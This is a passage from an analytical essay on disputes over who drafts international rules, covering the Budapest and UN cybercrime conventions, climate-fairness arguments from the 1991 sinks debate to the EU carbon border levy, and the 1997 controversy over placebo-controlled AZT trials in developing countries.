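Brazil had also called the Budapest Convention Western-biased and objected that it was absent from the drafting. At meetings of the BRICS group (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), it backed Russia's calls for a replacement. But in December 2019 Brazil began the process of joining the convention, and it is now a party. The 2001 text had not changed. Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted closer ties with Washington, had become president that January, and joining would also allow Brazil to help negotiate later protocols. Either reason could explain the change of mind, but the second would mean that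 Brazil's objection to being left out of the drafting had been sincere.

Helping to draft the convention did not guarantee consent either. South Africa helped negotiate it and signed it but never ratified it, citing worries about sovereignty. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, took part in preparing the text but never signed, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026). It objected to Article 32(b), though a former Council of Europe official has maintained that the Russians misread the article.

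### A second treaty, with everyone in the room

According to Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, Russia's alternative to the Budapest Convention began at a meeting of heads of security services in St Petersburg in July 2016, held under the auspices of the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency. In October 2017 Russia sent a full draft to all UN members. The United States and the Europeans opposed any universal treaty and told other countries to join Budapest. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start negotiations anyway.

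Talks on the UN cybercrime convention ran from 2022 to 2024 under an Algerian chair, Faouzia Boumaiza-Mebarki. Russia and its allies had put her forward and the West had opposed her, but *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) describes her as fair-minded. In the last session Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes on removing human rights safeguards, but only about twenty states voted for removing them each time. According to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, the General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi the following October.

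| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members, with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States | Any UN member that wished to take part |
| Who may join | States that all existing parties agree to invite | Any UN member |
| Parties | 82 in July 2026 | 3 in December 2026 (Azerbaijan, Qatar, Vietnam), with 40 needed for it to take effect |
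| Signed but not ratified | Ireland and South Africa | 93 of the 96 signatories |
| Main absentees | China, India, Russia | United States, and Japan as of October 2026 |

The figures come from the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The UN treaty has more signatures than the Budapest Convention has parties, but signing commits a state to little, and the UN treaty currently binds nobody. Its signatories include China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, as well as Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of European Union members.

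### What wider participation cost

The Budapest and UN conventions are more alike than one would expect from the arguments about them. In its own comparison, the Council of Europe found most of the crimes and the police powers "more or less identical". The UN drafters added the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, additions the Council of Europe's analysts thought useful. They left out copyright, which the Budapest convention covers. On these subjects, the wider group seems to have produced a list that fits more countries' concerns.

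The UN convention's safeguards are weaker than the Budapest Convention's. The Budapest Convention requires each party's law to provide "adequate protection of human rights and liberties" and names the European human rights convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject. The UN text refers only to domestic law and each state's obligations under international human rights law, without naming any treaty. This makes a practical difference for China, which has never ratified the covenant.

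The second difference is that the UN convention obliges states to pass the laws needed for the police powers it creates, but Article 24, on safeguards, contains no such instruction. The office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights complained that the article lists possible safeguards and leaves each government to decide when and how to apply them.

Screening is the third, and probably matters most. Before the Council of Europe invites a non-member country to join the Budapest Convention, officials examine that country's law and its protections, and all the existing parties must agree. The UN convention is open to every member state, so similar powers would be available to governments that nobody has checked. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, had warned that states could misuse the treaty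 for repression at home and abroad.

Defenders of the UN treaty have some good replies. Several of the features that critics attack are also in the Budapest Convention, including the use of police powers for any crime that leaves electronic evidence and orders that require companies to keep an investigation secret. The UN treaty also has a clause that Budapest lacks. It rules out reading the treaty as permission to suppress free expression and other basic freedoms. No earlier UN crime treaty had such a clause, and many governments regard it as an important innovation. Iran tried to delete it, along with other passages.

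The Budapest Convention's screening is also looser than it sounds. Members of the Council of Europe, such as Azerbaijan and Turkey, were exempt from it. Tunisia passed it and became a party in 2024, two years after issuing a decree on false news that its prosecutors have used against journalists.

Another reply is that a government can refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. This protects a dissident only if the country they have fled to is willing to refuse, and a universal treaty makes possible more pairings in which the host government agrees with the pursuing one.

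Defenders of the UN convention argue mainly that Budapest cannot help police get evidence from countries that will never join it. When EU governments backed signing, Denmark's justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, cited the rise in online fraud, hacking and child abuse, as heise's *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* reported. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged Indonesia to ratify before criminal syndicates outrun the law, and noted that it had helped write the text. Kazakhstan's interior ministry also took credit for part of the drafting, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins UN Convention to Combat Cybercrime*. Countries outside Budapest's original group cannot claim to have helped write that convention.

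On balance, the wider drafting did some harm, though less through the treaty's wording than through who may use it. The extent of the harm will depend on whether governments refuse abusive requests, which no one can know until the treaty is in force.

### How Russia and China used the authorship complaint

The complaint was useful because it was true. Critics in the Global South had called the Budapest Convention non-inclusive and European in spirit, and some former colonies thought it paid too little regard to sovereignty. In 2015 Russia and China joined Brazil, India and South Africa in a BRICS declaration that called for a universal, binding UN treaty on the criminal use of information technology. Russia was now speaking up for countries that had been absent from the drafting of the Budapest Convention, although it had been present itself.

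Western governments made this easier by resisting any universal treaty, which left Russia to write the first draft and to appear as the only large power that wanted everybody included. According to an article on CircleID, a website about the internet industry, the more American companies and Western campaigners attacked the treaty in the later stages of the talks, the more America's rivals cited the attacks as proof of Western self-interest.

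Russia's demands for the new treaty had little to do with who had written the old one. It asked for offences such as extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. It also disliked the word "cybercrime", and its 2017 draft used "information crime", which is broad enough to cover speech as well as attacks on computers. Russia did not get the term or the offences, and Meduza reported in August 2026 that it planned to ratify the treaty it had proposed only with reservations.

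In 2019, 79 states voted to write a new treaty, but in 2024 only about twenty voted with Iran against the safeguards. Most of the states that wanted a universal treaty therefore did not want a weaker one, and it was a mistake to treat all 79 as Russia's ideological allies. India was in both groups, which fits Kovacs's view that its objection had never been only about authorship.

Russia and China are trying again through a supplementary protocol, which governments are due to discuss at the UN in January 2027. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China has proposed offences that include online gambling, breaches of intellectual property and the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's longer list covers extremism, offences involving "historical content" and the criminal use of AI, and ends with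 a catch-all for any other intentional unlawful act that uses information technology and causes substantial harm.

The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have asked for proof of a gap before anyone fills it. Anjum and Abdalla agree with them about AI, since the convention is neutral about technology and using AI doesn't turn an act into a new kind of crime. But some of the proposals come from other countries and address real problems. Brazil, for instance, has raised online violence against women and children. If Western governments oppose any protocol, as they once opposed any treaty, they could push Brazil towards Russia a second time.

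The convention slows this process by letting its parties adopt a protocol only once there are 60 of them, and only by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. States that have signed but not ratified will have no vote, so governments that care about safeguards have a reason to ratify early.

### Votes, clubs and late joiners

The Dubai and UN cybercrime talks both ended in votes, with very different results. The 33 states that lost in Dubai included many whose companies ran the networks, and they could walk away without losing anything because the 1988 treaty was still in force. In the 2024 cybercrime talks, the losers were about twenty states that had wanted a UN convention more than anyone, so they accepted the result. A majority can settle a text by vote when the losing states need the agreement. Otherwise the vote only records the split, and if it breaks a promise of consensus,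 it gives undecided states a reason to leave as well.

At a session in January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for letting campaigners and other outside groups take part in meetings of the parties to the UN cybercrime convention. They disagreed on issues including how long a group's accreditation should last and whether the group may mention particular countries. Although every government helped to write the treaty, it can still shut out people whom some of those governments prosecute.

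A small group of states drafted the Budapest Convention, but it spread further than its critics predicted. Of its 82 parties, 37 are outside Europe, and 34 of those took no part in the negotiations. More than ten countries, including Nigeria, joined during the UN talks. The convention's influence also extends well beyond its members. The Council of Europe counted 134 states whose criminal law was in line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Most governments, then, did not refuse a treaty they found useful because foreigners had written it. But the holdouts include China and Russia, and Russia is a major source of cybercrime.

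Many governments have also declined to choose between the two treaties. By October 2026, 20 of the 37 non-European parties to Budapest had also signed the UN convention, as had several states invited to join Budapest, such as Kazakhstan and Malaysia.

A country that joins the Budapest Convention late gets a seat on the committee that interprets it and a part in writing any new protocol, but it has to accept the original text as it stands, and any existing party can block its entry. Brazil accepted those terms. India has not, though it has signed but not yet ratified the UN convention, which it did help write.

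## Climate: from "environmental colonialism" to national pledges

Climate talks raised the question of who had already used more than a fair share of something everyone needs, which the internet disputes hardly touched on. Poor countries accused rich ones of filling the atmosphere with greenhouse gases and then asking everybody to help clean up. Governments rewrote their treaties several times over three decades to meet that complaint, so the gains and drawbacks of each concession can be seen.

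### Dividing up the planet's sinks

The phrase "environmental colonialism" reached climate diplomacy largely through two Indian environmentalists. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991), written for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, applied it to the World Resources Institute (WRI), a Washington research group that had ranked India fifth among countries by responsibility for global warming. Governments were about to negotiate a climate convention, and Agarwal and Narain expected the American government to use the ranking there.

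Their argument was about sinks, the natural processes that remove greenhouse gases from the air. According to WRI's figures, people released 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Oceans, forests and soils absorbed 17,500 million tonnes, and the remaining 13,600 million stayed in the air and added to warming. The dispute was over how to divide responsibility for that remainder.

WRI assigned each country a share of the build-up equal to its share of emissions. This implicitly credits each country with a share of the sinks in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters receive the largest credit. Agarwal and Narain treated the sinks as common property and divided them by population. On their method, a country adds to the build-up only if it emits more than its people's share of what the planet can absorb.

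The table shows this calculation for carbon dioxide, in millions of tonnes a year, using percentages from *US idea that India and China must share blame for heating earth*, ThePrint's reprint of the argument.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 16.2% | 4.73% |
| Emissions | 1,050 | 4,550 |
| Share of the build-up, dividing sinks by emissions | 460 | 1,990 |
| Allowance, dividing sinks by population | 2,835 | 830 |
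| Emissions above the allowance | none | 3,720 |

India could therefore double its emissions and stay within its allowance. Its methane emissions, many of them from rice fields and cattle, were also just under its allowance. The American overshoot is larger than the amount WRI attributed to the United States because India and others left part of their allowances unused. Agarwal and Narain proposed that heavy emitters pay for those unused allowances.

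This changed the ranking substantially. Jodha (1992), in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, reported that the American share of net emissions of all greenhouse gases rose from 17% to 27.4%, while China's fell from 6.4% to 0.57%. China's remaining share presumably came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, which have no natural sink, so no country received an allowance for them.

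Agarwal and Narain got these results from WRI's own emissions data, so the whole change came from the rule for sharing the sinks. They also pointed out that WRI had taken Brazil's forest loss in 1987, an exceptional year of 8 million hectares, as the average for the decade, though it had accepted an estimate of about 2.3 million. Better satellite images can correct an error like this, but better data cannot settle who is entitled to the sinks, because that is a question of fairness.

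Harold Brookfield of the Australian National University objected to dividing natural sinks among countries by population. He argued that population had nothing to do with the sinks, and that the rule would give poor countries a growing advantage as their populations grew. He also thought it wrong to ignore a smaller polluter until the larger ones had stopped, which he compared to letting burglars go free until the police had caught every corporate fraudster. Fixing the population figures at a given year would answer his point about growth. His point about smaller polluters is harder to answer, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions however fairly countries share them. Yet Brookfield agreed that the burden at the time belonged to the rich countries, and he saw "an element" of environmental colonialism in their wish to protect the climate without giving up much comfort.

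Zhao Songqiao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepted much of the analysis but thought the word "colonialism" too strong. He suggested that WRI probably meant what it wrote about one world. The analysis and Zhao's view of WRI's motives could both be right, since well-meaning analysts can choose a method that favours their own country without noticing.

The population rule did not protect China forever. Thirty years later, in the same Indian centre's *Numbers Behind Climate Change*, Narain and Goswami (2021) counted "China and the developed world" together as having used 70% of the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

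### Subsistence and luxury

Agarwal and Narain also asked whether it was right to treat methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a large car. They called the farmer's emissions "survival emissions" and the car's "luxury emissions". The American philosopher Henry Shue turned this distinction into an argument about rights in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993).

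Economists had advised governments to cut emissions wherever cutting was cheapest. Shue objected that it also matters what the emissions are for. If people have a right to subsistence, and some can only afford to cook or farm in ways that release greenhouse gases, it is unjust to make them stop so that others can keep their luxuries. A permit market could have this effect without anyone intending it, because a wealthy driver can outbid a poor farmer for the same tonne of carbon.

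The argument applies better to people than to countries. India's low average includes wealthy households with large luxury emissions, and an exemption for India covers them too. Cheap renewable energy has also weakened the premise that the poor can afford only fossil fuels. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue acknowledged that carbon-free energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel but thought the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions still mattered. Today it probably protects access to energy, which rich countries can help provide without anyone burning more coal.

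### The price of a death

In 1995 a dispute broke out inside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate research for governments, over a technical method for putting a monetary value on deaths. For the panel's second assessment report, a group of economists was comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of the damage from warming, and they needed such a value to add deaths to the other damage.

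They used the value of a statistical life, which starts from what people would pay to reduce a small risk. In an example from the IPCC's next report, if each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that should save one life. If they were poorer and could pay only $1 each, the same life would be valued at $100,000.

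The chapter's lead author was David Pearce, an economist at University College London. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the chapter valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. *Ten-to-One Against Costing People's Lives for Climate Change* reports that Samuel Fankhauser, who co-wrote the chapter, had used $1.5 million for an American, $300,000 for a Russian and $150,000 for someone in China or Africa. He denied that these figures measured anyone's moral worth.

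The prices could determine whether acting on warming seemed worthwhile. If warming killed one person in a rich country and nine in poor ones, the deaths would cost $2.4 million at the chapter's prices, but $15 million if every life were valued at $1.5 million. Times Higher Education reported that the chapter's results suggested preventing the damage would cost more than suffering it.

Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a London campaign group, alerted developing countries to the analysis before the climate convention's first conference in spring 1995. India's delegation rejected it as "absurd and discriminatory", according to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*. A letter from the time, among the papers GCI submitted to the IPCC, used the same words and linked the method to a proposal to let rich countries meet their obligations by paying for cuts in poor ones.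 The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, had called the calculations "ludicrous" and protested to the IPCC.

In Geneva that summer, government delegations rejected the draft summary for policymakers as immoral and inaccurate, and asked for one value for every life, preferably the higher one. The summary that governments finally adopted, in the IPCC's 1995 report, did not go that far, but it acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries, and that life has a value beyond money. According to Global Dashboard, the authors also had to redo their analysis, but David Pearce insisted at the time that the chapter was finished and could not change. His version fits better with the next IPCC report, which mentioned the controversy over that chapter and described another approach, applying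 an average value to everyone.

The method is reasonable when a poor country is deciding how much to spend on safer roads, because the country should consider what its own people would give up for them. It works badly when one country's emissions kill people in another, because what the victims could afford to pay for their safety is no guide to what the emitter owes them.

Greater participation would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. Two of the chapter's seven authors worked at an Indian research institute, and the chapter had passed scientific and government review. The objection was to its content, and Tickell and India's delegates shared the value at stake, that a poor person's death matters as much as a rich person's. Tests of AI models also involve value choices, such as which harms to count and how much risk to accept.

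### From Rio to Paris

The treaties had to answer the fairness complaint without losing the countries that would pay for the answer.

| Agreement | Concession | Participation | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Rich countries take the lead | Nearly every state joined | No binding limit on anyone's emissions |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Only industrialised countries have targets | Most developing countries ratified, but the United States did not | Binding targets for a shrinking share of world emissions |
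| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Each country writes its own pledge, with finance for poor ones | The United States, China and India all made pledges | Nothing binding, and the conference did not adopt the text |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country sets its own target and renews it every five years | Nearly every state joined | States must submit a target but need not meet it |

The convention that governments signed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 gave all states "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that all have a duty to protect the climate but some have a heavier one. Poor countries could read this as an admission of guilt by rich countries, since poor countries produced only about 15% of carbon dioxide emissions from 1870 to 1986, according to the United Nations University, although they had 76% of the world's people. Rich countries could read it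 as a statement that they could afford to do more. The United States accepted a special leadership role but no legal liability.

The ambiguity helped everyone to sign, but the convention turned the principle into a fixed list of industrialised countries. Greece and Ireland had targets under Kyoto, but South Korea and Mexico did not because they were not on the list. China became the world's largest emitter in about 2006 and still had no target.

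In 1995 governments agreed that the next round of talks would create no new commitments for developing countries. The US Senate responded in July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any protocol that bound industrialised countries unless it also set commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Senate, too, was objecting to how the burden was distributed, because American factories would pay while their competitors didn't. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

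In its resolution, the Senate opposed both the exemption and any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. A treaty that bound China might therefore still have failed in the Senate, and China would probably have rejected it. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, and its second round of targets covered only about a seventh of world emissions.

By 2009 governments wanted a successor that included everyone. In July the G8, a group of eight large industrial powers, proposed to halve global emissions by 2050 and offered to cut its members' own by 80%. Suppose that rich countries produced 60 of every 100 tonnes in 1990. Halving the total leaves 50 tonnes, of which rich countries would keep 12. Developing countries would get 38, slightly less than the 40 they produced in 1990, while their population was likely to double. Each person there would have to emit about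 half as much as in 1990, and people in rich countries would still emit about twice as much as people in developing ones. Common Dreams (2009) reported that people in the developing world saw common targets as unfair and "even imperialist". India relied on the same per-person comparison. During the Copenhagen talks in December, domain-b's *India's per capita emission 70% below world average* (2009) also put the country's per-person emissions 93% below the American level.

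In the first week at Copenhagen, a draft leaked that the Danish hosts had shared with a few governments. Ten days later the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled most of the final text among themselves. The text contained no caps for developing countries and promised them $100 billion a year by 2020, so it largely met the complaint about distribution. But Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected, largely because a few states had written it behind closed doors. The conference only "took note" of the accord.

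A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts ran a more open process, and governments adopted much the same substance, with only Bolivia objecting. Tempers had cooled by then and governments badly needed a success, so the open process doesn't fully explain the result. Still, the episode is unusually good evidence that governments can object to who wrote a text without objecting to what it says.

The Paris Agreement made self-set pledges permanent, so no government could say that a target had been imposed on it. The agreement also softened the old division between rich and poor countries by adding "in the light of different national circumstances" to the Rio formula. The phrase came from a joint US-Chinese announcement the year before. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers noticed that one sentence obliged rich countries to adopt economy-wide targets, and the hosts changed "shall"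 to "should" so that President Obama could join without Senate approval.

Self-set pledges have done better than their critics feared, but not well enough to meet the Paris Agreement's goal. The UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), which the climate convention's members discussed in November 2026 but did not adopt, notes that some estimates before Paris projected more than 4°C of warming. It puts the projection at about 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans in full. Cheaper solar and wind power account for some of that fall. The draft counted 167 parties with new pledges, but the United States was no longer a party, since its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

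The rich countries' record sustains the charge of double standards. The draft noted that they needed to cut emissions by 25–40% from 1990 levels by 2020 and did not. They also missed the deadline for the $100 billion a year in climate finance, though a version of the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) from three days earlier acknowledged that they had exceeded that sum in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The ozone treaty's fund

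Governments had already handled a similar complaint in the 1987 Montreal Protocol while keeping binding limits. The treaty required countries to cut their use of CFCs and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of them could wait ten years before the limits applied. Parties also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

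China and India stayed out at first because extra time to comply would not pay for the new factories they would need. Agarwal and Narain noted that the two countries together produced only 2% of the chemicals, yet people in the West described their future refrigerators as a threat to the planet. That complaint resembles Pakistan's worry about AI, since both concern limits on something a country has barely begun to do.

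In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and decisions needed a majority in each group. Agarwal and Narain called the sums "paltry" and wrote that the United States had agreed only under European pressure. Even so, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and both later phased out CFCs under binding limits. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

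Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* attributes this kind of generosity partly to bargaining power. Rich states had rarely needed the voluntary cooperation of poor ones, but they needed it to protect the ozone layer.

Climate negotiators could not simply copy the Montreal model. A small number of companies made CFCs, and substitutes were being developed, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Cutting emissions also costs far more. Developing countries estimate that their current climate plans need $455–584 billion a year, several thousand times what the ozone fund first offered. The Montreal model works best when a rule affects few producers and the extra cost is small enough for someone to pay.

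### The European carbon border levy

When countries choose their own climate targets, those with strict targets worry that their factories will move to countries with lax ones. The European Union responded with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began charging for imports in January 2026 after a trial period of reporting. It covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions released in making the goods, at the price that European producers pay. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €75, the importer will owe €150 once the levy is fully in force in 2034. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

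Opponents have called this green imperialism and, more often, protectionism. *‘You Caused the Mess’* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told a Berlin audience in October 2026 that Europe had caused the mess and that rich countries had failed to deliver the support they owed. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) quoted him contrasting India's 17% of the world's population with its contribution to emissions, which is essentially the 1991 argument. *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) reports that small Indian steel exporters also face new costs for measuring and reporting emissions.

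The levy conflicts with the climate treaties' principle that a country's duties should depend on its wealth and history, because it charges the same for a tonne of carbon whether the steel comes from Germany or India. European officials can fairly answer that they regulate only goods sold in Europe, and that they are withdrawing their own producers' free emission allowances as the levy comes in. They can add that India could charge for carbon itself and keep the money. An Indian official could reply that this still makes India adopt Europe's policy at close to Europe's price.

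The obvious concession would be to return the revenue from the EU's carbon border levy to poorer exporting countries for cleaner factories. The levy has no exemption for the poorest countries, and its revenue goes to European budgets. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, combined trade restrictions with a grace period and a fund for developing countries.

Countries that object to carbon border levies don't all have the same grievance. Environment ministers from the BRICS group rejected the levies as trade barriers in August (Choubey, 2026, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*). In September, their leaders issued a declaration that also defended a continuing role for fossil fuels (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Carbon tax ‘undermines developing nation efforts’*). Russia, which has challenged the levy at the World Trade Organization, is on the 1992 list of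 industrialised countries and can't claim a history of low emissions, as India can.

India's own objection looks more negotiable. In October it agreed with the EU to cooperate on carbon pricing and monitoring, according to Webindia123's *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation* (2026). If India's carbon price counts against the EU's carbon border levy, some of the money will stay in India. Business Standard's *Important that EU listens to India's concerns on CBAM* (2026) reported that Finland's climate minister had urged the EU to listen to India's concerns.

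### Trade measures at the climate conferences

Developing countries tried for several years to get these measures onto the agenda of the annual UN climate conferences. They succeeded in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, after Bolivia proposed an agenda item on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes India and China. According to Oxford Economics, governments reaffirmed there that climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not be arbitrary or discriminatory restrictions on trade. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on trade each year from 2026 to 2028. According to OGN News, this was the first time a conference's main decision mentioned trade measures.

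One of the people who negotiated the principle for the 1992 convention remarked in Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* that it finally had a place to be discussed after more than thirty years. The final text did not criticize the levy itself, although an earlier draft had noted its possible effects "with concern". The EU kept the levy. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had called doing so a red line, according to Hungarian Conservative's *COP30 in Belém*.

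The first of the dialogues took place during the June 2026 talks in Bonn, which ended in "gridlock", according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). In November, the conference in Antalya, Turkey, did not adopt a main decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Governments also failed to agree on "response measures", the agenda item on how one country's climate policies affect others.

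Accounts of the failure differ. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blamed a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blamed the EU and said more than 100 countries opposed its demand. It reported that many developing countries would have accepted the pact even though it did too little about the levy and climate finance, and that one delegate called Europe hypocritical for seeking African gas while demanding an end to fossil fuels.

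But Fiji and Panama sided with the EU in the final huddle. Small islands have the most to lose from a weak agreement, and some of their governments were evidently more worried about rising seas than about European pressure.

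## Bioethics: drug trials, the UNESCO declaration and the cloning vote

In the climate talks, poorer countries accused richer ones of imperialism. In a 1997 dispute over medical research, both sides appealed to the same code of ethics. American critics accused their own government of treating African and Asian women as second-class patients, and Ugandan doctors accused the critics of imposing Western ethics on Uganda.

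### Placebos in Bangkok and Abidjan

In February 1994 American health officials announced that the drug AZT, also called zidovudine, could prevent many mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Researchers in the United States and France had given some HIV-positive pregnant women AZT and others a placebo. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the interim results in *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant* (1994). An estimated 25.5% of the babies in the placebo group caught the virus, against 8.3% in the AZT group. The researchers stopped recruiting and offered AZT to the women on placebo who had not yet given birth.

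Few poor countries could provide the treatment. Women took pills five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy, received AZT through a drip during labour, and gave their babies syrup every six hours for six weeks. The drug alone cost about $800, which American officials put at 80 times the annual health budget per person in many of the countries that needed it, according to a White House file that includes Thurman's *Statement of Short Course AZT* (1998).

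In June 1994 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva recommended the full treatment for industrialised countries and an immediate search for simpler ones elsewhere. It advised that trials with a placebo group would give the fastest valid results. Researchers then planned or started 16 trials in developing countries, and 15 of them included women who would get no active drug. CDC and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded nine of the 15.

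CDC's trial in Bangkok, run with Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University, had a typical design. The researchers randomly assigned 397 women to AZT or placebo. The women took pills twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour, and the babies got no drug. This short course cost about $50. The researchers also supplied infant formula, because breastfeeding can pass on the virus. Ethics committees in Thailand and at CDC approved the plan.

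Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the American campaign group Public Citizen, protested to the US health secretary in April 1997. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos to HIV-infected Pregnant Women* (1997) accused the government of a "dangerous double standard", because both of its studies in the United States gave every woman effective drugs. The group estimated that about 1,000 babies would die needlessly.

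Lurie and Wolfe did not object to testing cheaper treatments. They argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that September that the American trial had already given good reason to think a short course would work better than no treatment. Researchers still needed to find out whether it would work about as well as the long course, and they could do so by giving one group of women the short course and another the long one.

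Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, went further in the same issue, arguing in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (1997) that researchers may use a placebo only when no effective treatment exists. She relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, which promised every patient in a study, including the control group, the "best proven" treatment. She also compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor African-American men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972, deceiving them and leaving them untreated long after penicillin became available. Defenders of that study had argued that the men would not have been treated anyway, and Angell saw the same reasoning in the claim that a placebo matched the "local standard of care" in Africa.

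### Who was imposing on whom

Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, and David Satcher, the director of CDC, replied two weeks later in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They agreed that testing drugs on poor people solely for the benefit of rich countries was wrong, but said these trials were meant to find a treatment the women's own countries could afford. They added that nobody had shown the long course worked in such settings, and that a health ministry needed a definitive answer about whether a treatment was safe and effective there. They called the comparison with Tuskegee unfair.

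They also quoted a letter from Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan committee on AIDS research. Mbidde insisted that Ugandans, not NIH, were conducting the trials in Uganda, on their own people and for their people's good. David Ho, an American AIDS researcher, reported in *Time* that Mbidde had used the phrase "ethical imperialism". Danstan Bagenda and Philippa Musoke-Mudido, two researchers in Uganda, wrote in the *Washington Post* that they were suspicious of people who claimed to speak for Africans without ever having worked with them.

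Each side accused the other of a kind of imperialism. The critics thought rich countries were exporting lower standards, and the White House file summed up one of their complaints as "colonialism at its worst". The Ugandans thought Americans were overruling the judgement of the doctors who knew the patients. Neither side's reply really answered the other, because the critics were objecting to double standards and the Ugandans to who was making the decisions.

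The African researchers' involvement matters a great deal, but it does not show that the women agreed. Lurie and Wolfe pointed out that researchers in poor countries usually come from a higher social class than the people they study. That argument alone is too broad, since it would let outsiders overrule almost any decision an African institution made. The evidence about consent is stronger. The *New York Times* interviewed a participant in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, who knew that there were different kinds of pill but assumed that if one didn't work against AIDS, another would. She had apparently not understood that she might get no treatment at all.

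Pressure for placebos sometimes came from outside the host country. Angell mentioned that NIH had pressed Marc Lallemant, a French researcher working in Thailand, to add a placebo group to a trial he had designed without one. In that case an American agency argued for a lower standard than the researcher in Thailand had chosen.

Ronald Bayer, a public health professor at Columbia University, thought the rhetoric about imperialism misdescribed the quarrel. In *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* (1998), he argued that the two sides shared ethical principles but disagreed about how to apply them in very unequal conditions. He noted that Varmus and Satcher had declined to argue that a placebo was acceptable because the women would otherwise have received no treatment. They instead defended the placebo group on scientific grounds, which he thought let them avoid the harder question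 of how to weigh the interests of women in a trial against those of women waiting for its result. In his view, the injustice lay in a world economy where an effective treatment existed but most patients couldn't get it.

### What the Thai trial settled

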